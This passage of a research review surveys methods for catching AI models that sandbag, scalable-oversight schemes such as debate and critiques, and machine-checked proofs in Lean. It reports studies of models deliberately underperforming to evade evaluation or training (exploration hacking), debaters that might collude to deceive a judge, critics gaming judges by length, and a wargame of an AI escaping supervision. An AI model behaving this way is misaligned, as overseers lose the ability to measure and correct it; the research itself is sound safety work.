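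Training on one correct demonstration from a test restored both sandbagging models' full performance on that test. The blue team ran out of time before it could try this on the hacking exercises, where it would probably have caught Oak. Training on demonstrations from other tests, where the models were not sandbagging, did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse requests. This is less encouraging than the 2024 results, in which training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on another.

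The demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. If 10 of 100 models sandbag, and one demonstration raises the scores of all 10 and of 20 honest models, only a third of the models that improved are sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can ignore this problem and use the score after training. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training on the tests they care about.

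Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags in pursuit of a goal. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, so there was no written plan for the blue team to find. A model that reasons about its strategy could be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to attempts to elicit its abilities. Both sandbaggers came from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B. Because the study had only ten models, five of them from a practice game, and one blue team, Taylor and colleagues do not estimate how often such methods would succeed.

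### Editing the model's activations

Several methods from 2026 change the model's activations while it is answering. Le and colleagues recorded the activations of a locked model on the same questions with and without the password. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, v, along which the honest and sandbagging states differ. If h is the list of activations at some layer, its coordinate along v is the product h·v. They then ran the model without the password and replaced this coordinate with t, its average value in the honest state:

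new h = h − (h·v)v + t·v

They call this reference-grafting. In one small model, the coordinate was about −28 in the locked state and +68 in the honest state. As they moved it from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low for a little over half the way and then rose sharply, with the midpoint of the rise at around +31. This explains why the simpler method of setting the coordinate to zero often fails. Accuracy is still low at zero, which is less than a third of the way from −28 to +68.

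On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting at a few well-chosen layers recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. Reference-grafting does not need correct answers, and two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. A direction taken from school science questions also recovered about 90 per cent of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge, so it seems to represent that the model is withholding something, whatever the subject.

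But the direction depends on what made the model sandbag. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model locked by fine-tuning. Grafting also failed on circuit-broken models, which are trained further so that their activations shift at many layers whenever the password is missing. It made these models slightly worse, recovering −11 per cent of the gap, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19 per cent. When the model wrote free text and the suppression was spread over many words, grafting failed in three of four trials.

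The scoring method can hide such a failure. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model that other researchers had published. Grafting appeared to recover 89 per cent of the gap when they looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's written answers were often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35 per cent when they counted only coherent ones.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) explain why the choice of layer matters in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. The early layers write a sandbagging signal, and a later layer reads it and determines the answer. An edit before the last write does not last, because the model writes the signal again, and an edit after the answer is determined comes too late. With a single edit in between, they recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 per cent.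 The runs covered three models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

For circuit-broken models, Tan and colleagues needed a different method, which inserts stored activations from a prompt that contains the password. It worked on all three models. An outside tester would not have the password, although the researchers report that the method depended surprisingly little on the password's exact content.

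Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They treated heads whose activations vary together as connected and found that sandbagging weakened the connections within groups of heads. Switching off the heads that lost the most connections recovered part of the withheld ability and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was answering honestly. A stronger version of the method learns small adjustments to those heads from correct demonstrations. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 16.5 to 76.8 per cent on a general-knowledge test where a prompt had told the model to underperform.

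On two password-locked Mistral models, this version reached about 52 per cent, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reached 28 and 18. Fine-tuning is therefore less dependable than the experiments by Greenblatt and Le suggest. But prompting with five worked examples reached 58 and 51 per cent, so the more elaborate method had no clear advantage on these models. Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that the lost connections cause sandbagging.

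Results need particular caution when models sandbag because a prompt tells them to. In *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, training raised the scores of such models by making them worse at following the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), not by teaching them to avoid sandbagging. Le and colleagues say that nobody has tested their method on sandbagging that arises naturally.

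### Never trying the good answer

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model tries, so a model can influence how training changes it by deliberately avoiding good attempts. Researchers call this *exploration hacking*. If all the attempts in a group score zero, their advantages are all zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

Partial credit makes it harder for a model to keep holding back. If four attempts at a program pass 2, 3, 2 and 4 of ten tests, the last gets an advantage of about +1.5, and training makes attempts like it more likely even though it still fails six tests.

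In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter models to underperform, then tried to recover the ability with reinforcement learning. One model passed about 65 per cent of the tests on programming tasks, but only about 20 per cent when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Further reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. A version trained less strongly to underperform improved to two or three times its initial performance. Another model, answering biology questions with a search tool, improved on tasks with no sign of an evaluation and got worse on tasks with one, although the training rewarded correct answers in both cases.

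Fine-tuning on demonstrations worked where reinforcement learning had failed, because it does not depend on the model's own attempts. On the biology questions, ten steps of fine-tuning on correct examples raised accuracy from 80 to 98 per cent. On the programming tasks, about 100 steps restored full performance. The programming demonstrations came from a much smaller model, and the researchers kept only the ones that performed well.

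Another language model could also reliably tell the sandbagging model from honest but weaker models, even though it saw only the final programs and short justifications. It did better than the blue team in the auditing game, probably because Jang's models had learned to make deliberate mistakes, whereas Cedar and Oak had learned to imitate a real weaker model. Adding random noise to the weights also raised the sandbagging model's score for a while before it ruined the model.

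Jang and colleagues then tested whether leading models would do this without special training. They gave 12 models a set of virology questions, together with files from which the models could learn that they were in training. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged from their reasoning whether they were underperforming to avoid being changed. It judged this to be the case in 23.3 per cent of trials when the files contained a full explanation of the situation and 17.9 per cent when they contained little information. When the information came in the prompt, exploration hacking was rare unless the prompt also encouraged strategic thinking. Jang and colleagues conclude that these models can reason about the strategy but mostly do not act on it.

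That seems a fair summary of the prompt experiments, but 17.9 per cent is not small. However, occasional underperformance would achieve little, because training reinforces the attempts on which the model does well. The experiment did not include actual training, so it could not show whether any of these models would keep underperforming. The audited models, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also older than today's leading ones.

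The experiments are also limited because the test models all belong to one family and reason openly about underperforming, and Jang and colleagues used only one reinforcement learning algorithm. A different algorithm or longer training might have recovered more. They also deliberately trained the models to behave this way, so their experiments do not show when the behaviour would arise by itself. If the behaviour did arise by itself, it would undermine the third of Redwood Research's claims, that training removes the cause of poor performance. A model could use the same strategy to withhold skills that developers want, such as help with safety research.

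### When nobody can demonstrate the task

All of these tests use tasks with known answers, such as multiple-choice questions and programs that pass or fail a set of checks. The method with the best record, training on a correct demonstration, requires a demonstrator who can do the task. In the auditing game, the demonstrations came from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model than any of the five under test. None of these studies examined a model more capable than every available demonstrator, so conclusions about such a model have to be inferred from their results.

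Demonstrations from a weaker source would probably recover part of the ability, as happened with Llama 7B. Without the password, nobody would have known how much was still missing. Jang and colleagues got full recovery from a smaller model's programs, but they could run tests to pick out the good ones. No such test exists for a research plan or an economic policy. Tan and colleagues mention a 2026 method for this problem, by Ryd and others, that combines weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning.

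Correct demonstrations on easier tasks would help if the model holds back in the same way on every task. The auditing game suggests that they would help little if the model sandbags only on certain tests. Reinforcement learning would need a grader who can recognise good attempts. Without one, good attempts would get no more reward than bad ones, so the model would not even have to avoid making them to keep training from reinforcing them.

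Editing activations looks more promising here because it needs an example of the model being honest rather than an example of the right answer. A tester could look for the activation direction associated with honesty on questions that people can check, then apply it to questions they cannot. But the honest example is hard to get. A password-free version of reference-grafting recovered only about 28 per cent of the gap on hazardous-knowledge questions. And if an edit changed the model's answer to a question that nobody can grade, the tester could not tell whether the new answer was better.

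*Propensities Please* (2026) instead tests whether a model is disposed to sandbag at all. The researchers give the model ordinary data-analysis questions that it can answer and tell it that success will count as evidence of a dangerous ability to falsify research results. They also train it on invented documents that make this claim more believable. If its score then falls, the model is willing to sandbag, and its low scores on other tests deserve suspicion, including on tasks beyond human ability. If the score does not fall, the model may be honest, or it may not have believed the claim.

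## Can people judge such outputs with help from other AI systems?

Developers cannot reward a better answer if nobody can tell that it is better. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that use AI assistance to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. But the assistant may be wrong, so researchers need to find out whether its help makes people more accurate or only more confident.

### Non-experts with help, scored against experts

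In 2021 Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, proposed a test called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from experts. Like anyone using a superhuman system, they have a capable assistant that they cannot fully trust or check. Experts then grade the result.

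Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with an answer key in place of the experts. One group answered exam questions from a test called MMLU, many of which require specialist knowledge. Another had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants could chat as they liked with a model of 52 billion parameters, which is small and old by today's standards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

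| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Each figure for people comes from only four participants. The researchers left out a fifth participant in each group who had outperformed the model when working alone.

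People beat the model because they could make up for some of its weaknesses. They asked it for quotations and looked them up in the story. They asked it whether each answer option was true or false, restarting the conversation between options, to see whether it contradicted itself. They also learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic. But they saw the correct answer after every question, which showed them which methods worked. The help also made them too confident. When the group's vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

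Methods that help people judge answers below expert level may not work above it. People can check a quotation against a story, but the evidence for a superhuman answer may be as hard to judge as the answer itself. A more capable model may also have fewer weaknesses that people can spot. If a method stopped working at that level, no expert could detect the failure by grading the results. Bowman and colleagues do not claim that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee much more capable systems. They hope researchers can develop methods that work at the first attempt on many different tasks, which would be some reason to trust those methods on a new task.

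### Pointing out flaws

With *critiques*, one model gives an answer, and another model, or a second copy of the same one, looks for specific flaws in it. A person then checks each alleged flaw and decides whether to accept the answer. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find.

But critics also object to correct answers. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are flawed, and a critic objects to 9 of those and to 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only a third of its 27 objections are justified, so someone who believes them all rejects 18 correct answers. If they can check the objections, they have 27 to examine instead of 100 answers, but they still miss the one flawed answer the critic didn't object to.

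*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps weaker AI models judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and abstract visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer defended its answer and there was no critic. Adding the critic raised the judges' score for recognising both correct and incorrect answers by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

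In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges tended to treat its disagreement as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues regard this explanation of why only some pairings benefited as a hypothesis, since they had only five. If it is right, a superhuman critic would easily be better than a human judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it is much less certain that people could check its objections.

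### Ten questions to find one error

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. The debaters can narrow a long dispute to a claim small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose a company's accounts start from an agreed balance and contain 1,024 transactions. Debater A gives a closing balance, and debater B says it is wrong. The judge has time to check only one addition. A must now state the balance after transaction 512. If B accepts that figure, the error must be in the second half, and if B rejects it, there must be an error in the first half. A then states the balance in the middle of the disputed half, and so on. Ten rounds shrink the dispute as follows:

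1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

When only one transaction remains, both debaters accept the balance before it and disagree about the balance after it, so the judge does the addition and declares a winner. If A's closing balance is false, at least one addition must be wrong, and an honest B can lead the judge to it. If A is right and B is lying, B ends up disputing a correct addition. If there were only one error, a judge who instead checked one transaction at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it. Twenty rounds would be enough for a million transactions.

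According to the summary in *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result, that a judge limited to quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

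The method requires an argument that can be divided into steps, with a short statement of the result so far after each one. In financial accounts, the running balance serves this purpose, but an argument for an economic policy has no obvious equivalent.

The judge must also get the last step right. High average accuracy gives little protection against a dishonest debater who knows the judge's weaknesses. A judge who assesses 99 per cent of the steps correctly will still misjudge about ten of the 1,024, and the debater can put the error in one of those.

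Debaters must also genuinely oppose each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. Finally, the honest debater must be able to identify which half contains the error.

### When neither side can find the flaw

B can easily find the error in the accounts by keeping a separate running total. In other arguments, B may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. If B has to guess in every round, the chance of reaching a single wrong step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If B misses it, the judge finds a correct step and declares A the winner.

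This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments arose naturally in an earlier empirical study by Barnes (2020). The judge cannot solve the problem by ruling for B whenever B says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could then defeat every correct argument by saying the same thing.

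Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose giving the debaters different tasks. The *prover* divides the claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator* only says how probable each one is. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. They debate that smaller claim in the same way, and continue until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to evaluate.

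For example, a prover claims that a program works and supports this with several smaller claims. The estimator considers one of them only 60 per cent likely to be true. If that estimate is unreasonably low, an honest prover can challenge it and supply evidence. If the program has a flaw that neither of them can find, the prover cannot show that any estimate is wrong, so the estimator remains doubtful and the claim fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power.

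But this means that an estimator might also defeat honest arguments by setting every probability slightly too low. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to be true and each has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If each claim has a probability of 99 per cent, that falls to 37 per cent. The prover would have to win a dispute over a difference of less than one percentage point. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences. For example, a conclusion that needs only 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to hold up remains almost certain if the probability of each drops from 80 to 75 per cent.

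The protocol rejects correct arguments that have no stable form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that human judgements are imprecise, and that people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on combining many of them exactly. An earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The theorem describes idealised players, so it does not show that training would produce models that play as they do.

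### What happened with real judges

Many early experiments used stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in three sets of experiments (Michael and others, 2023; Khan and others, 2024; Kenton and others, 2024) were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues object that this requirement makes consultancy look worse than it needs to, because it forces a model to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

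In Khan's study, debate helped when the story was hidden from judges, but this advantage weakens when judges can read the text. Kenton's 2024 study, which included mathematics, programming and logic, found smaller benefits or none. Debate may therefore have helped partly because debaters quoted evidence the judge had not seen. The hidden text can represent an expert's knowledge, but a person judging a superhuman answer might have all the evidence and still not understand it.

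In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge arguments about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, which would consist of mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant read one debate and chose between the two statements before and after reading it. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

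Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from somewhat below chance (50 per cent) to somewhat above it. With a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The two groups started about ten points apart, which may explain part of the difference in how much their accuracy changed. When groups of people combined their answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

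AI judges did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, possibly by chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss the debates. On panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. On diverse panels, the reverse was true.

### When the gap in ability grows

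Engels and colleagues had models of different abilities play four games in which one side represents a supervisor and the other a system trying to get past it. They estimated how often the supervisor would win if the other side were 400 points ahead on a general Elo scale. In chess, a player that far behind would expect to score about 9 per cent of the points.

| Game | What the supervisor must do | Estimated success |
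|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest figure only because guessing alone gives 50 per cent. The estimates also account for a chain of supervisors, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one and oversight must succeed at every step.

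On one set of debate questions, more capable judges were more accurate, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. Engels and colleagues find this promising, because supervision would then improve as models do. On another set, neither the judge's capability nor the debater's made much difference. The first result is encouraging mainly for AI judges, since people do not get more capable with each new generation of models. The models were also prompted to play their roles, and real attempts to evade supervision could look quite different.

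### Debate as a grader during training

Training can teach a model to exploit its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic reduces this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

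Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell after an early peak. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and training without a critic. The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because on a task without known answers nobody would know when to stop training.

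This worked only because they limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to go wrong in this way unless developers restrict the players. But a short limit can also prevent the critic from fully explaining a real flaw. A critic that wins almost every time is easy to notice, but one that fools the judge less often might be noticed only by comparing the judge's decisions with known answers.

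### Dividing a task into parts

People can also try to judge a large piece of work by judging its parts. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones, answered them and stated its confidence in each answer. People answered the smaller questions on which its confidence was below 80 per cent and could correct its other answers. The model then combined the answers into a final one.

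On questions where the model had been least confident, this raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points for factual questions that required a search, 18 for very hard exam questions and 25 for questions about long texts. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception, probably because the model's questions were about the subject of a conversation rather than whether the speaker was deceiving anyone, according to Xu and colleagues. Each of these figures is based on few questions, since there were only 191 in all.

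A better division might help, such as asking what the speaker knows, what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and whether the two differ. But whoever writes those questions must already understand how the deception could work. People can also miss some problems when they check the parts separately, as when each step of a plan is harmless but the steps together are dangerous.

Small errors can also add up. If an answer is right only when all 20 of its independent parts are right, and people judge each part correctly 95 per cent of the time, they judge all 20 correctly only 36 per cent of the time. Debate avoids most of this work by having the judge check a single disputed part, but it depends on a debater who can find the part that is wrong.

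People may also have less to do than the method suggests. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used a later version in which the model explained why each part mattered. On a set of questions about cultures, the model filled in 96 per cent of the parts before people saw them. It left nothing blank in 86.5 per cent of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

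### Using people where the AI is unsure

If people and AI systems make different mistakes, combining their judgements can be better than relying on either alone. Researchers call this *human-AI complementarity*. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, which raters had to mark as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7 per cent of them, and a majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6 per cent.

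The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the share of usable runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where this was 62 per cent or less, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5. Using human verdicts for these sentences raised overall accuracy by

(71.3 − 60.5) × 280 / 1,918 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

to 89.3 per cent. It rose to 91.3 when the people also saw web pages and quotations that the AI had found.

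Raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasons did worse than unassisted raters on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. Showing only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a short form of debate, made no difference. Later, when the raters had more practice, the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

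This success has been hard to repeat on other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that combining human and AI answers raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, but the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive conversations. Groups of three people were right on 62.5 per cent of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent. But even the best rules for choosing between human and AI answers did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two alone.

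People were less likely to correct the AI when they had assistance. When raters saw up to three answers suggested by Sonnet, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong was 20.6 per cent, compared with 36.7 per cent without help. On the questions Sonnet got right, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher with help, so the loss barely showed in overall accuracy. Raters recognised unsafe detailed plans as unsafe 81.2 per cent of the time with help and 89.7 per cent without it. The study did not assign help in a way that proves it caused these differences, but Jain's results point in the same direction.

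### Mistakes that the judge shares

An AI critic or judge is little help in catching a mistake that it would make itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine models judged answers to questions from many subjects without seeing the answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. More accurate models also tend to resemble the judges more, but a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave a smaller model from its own family, Qwen2.5-7B, a higher mark than the more accurate Llama-3.1-70B.

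Suppose an answering model and a checking model are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of φ, the share is

0.2 × 0.2 + φ × 0.2 × 0.8

Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, which would raise the share to 13.6 per cent. The correlation between the errors of people and a model was about 0.41, which would raise the share to 10.6 per cent. A person is therefore a more independent check than another company's model, but still far from fully independent.

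Developers can try to preserve that independence by asking people for a verdict before showing them any AI advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But it helps only as long as people are right about some of the questions the AI gets wrong.

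## What does a machine-checked proof establish when no one can read it?

In mathematics, *formal verification* can replace the human or AI judge. A small, fixed program checks that every step of a proof follows from stated axioms, regardless of how convincing the proof sounds.

Mathematicians were using computers to check proofs before today's AI systems existed. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that nobody can stack spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof by computer, which ran from 2003 to 2014. AI has made such projects much faster. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that AI agents from Anthropic took 11 days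 in 2026 to write a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task for which a mathematician held a five-year grant.

### How a proof checker works

Most of this work now uses Lean. People and AI systems write proofs with abbreviations and automated shortcuts, and a large program expands these into a very simple language. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the expanded proof. If a bug in the large program produces a faulty proof, the kernel should reject it.

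To check that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel only has to apply definitions. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, and it defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Since 2 is S(1) and 1 is S(0),

2 + 2 = S(2 + 1) = S(S(2 + 0)) = S(S(2)) = 4

Logical steps are just as mechanical. In Lean, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When someone applies the function to a proof, the kernel confirms that the proof is a proof of A and accepts the result as a proof of B. A long proof consists of a huge number of such steps.

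Definitions alone are not enough for ordinary mathematics, so Lean has three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another allows things that count as the same, such as 1/2 and 2/4, to become a single object. The third allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Mathematicians rarely work directly from these axioms and instead build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.

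### What people still have to trust

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains how to interpret claims of this kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. The first thing to ask is whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Buzzard gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

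The statement looks right, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody can prove it. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If the condition were "n ≥ 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, and the kernel would accept a very short proof of a theorem that has nothing to do with Fermat's.

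An expert can spot such mistakes in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 additional lines because Mathlib does not yet contain all the concepts involved. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers Axiom's proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is evidence against mistakes that would make the classification false, since Axiom's system could not then have proved it, but not against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

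The proof also must not assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean lets anyone add an axiom, including one that asserts the Riemann Hypothesis, and it has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof. Both are easy to detect, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on.

Finally, the kernel must be *sound*, meaning it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Lean's kernel has had bugs that made it unsound. Breitner (2026), *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in discoveries of these bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen any agent do this unless asked to.

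The usual precaution is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because they are unlikely to have the same bug. But they all implement the same logic, so a flaw in the logic itself would affect every one of them. Breitner therefore supervised Claude in building con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof that it accepts only consistent mathematics. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent and relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. He also notes that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in the language Rust, together with a proof that it follows the same checking procedure.

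### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all other complex numbers except 1. The points where it equals zero are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The formal statement in Mathlib fits on one line. In ordinary notation it reads:

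if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

The exception for 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, even where the zeta function has none.

Alpöge did not write this statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, long before anyone had a proof of the statement. The project also used the theory to prove a well-known theorem of Dirichlet's about primes, which would have been difficult if the definitions had been badly wrong.

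Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his checks on the day of the announcement. The table lists results from Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| What could be wrong | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not compile | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| The proof uses an altered Mathlib in which familiar terms have a new meaning | Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical |
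| The proof assumes something extra | List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
| The theorems differ from the intended statements | Compare them with separately stated versions | All five match |
| A kernel accepts a false step | Run nanoda, a kernel in Rust | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| | Run con-leche | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| | Run lean4lean | Accepted, five files only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

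The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process one kind of definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. The result for con-leche comes from a newer version. Lean's own kernel was still checking the exported proof when Sutherland last updated the page.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and Lean's official kernel and con-ron had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The communities ran the kernels on an exported file that contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with the check.

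These checks address every item on Buzzard's list. Sutherland ran his with Claude Code, a product of Alpöge's employer, but the files are public, and anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks. Claude helped to write one of the kernels that accepted the proof, but nanoda, lean4lean and Lean's own kernel also accepted it. The theorem could be false only if several separately written programs were all wrong about the same proof, or if the experts who vetted one line and the definitions behind it missed an error. Both seem very unlikely.

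The four other theorems include the corresponding claim for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The communities' statement certifies only the Riemann Hypothesis, but Sutherland's checks cover all five theorems.

### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

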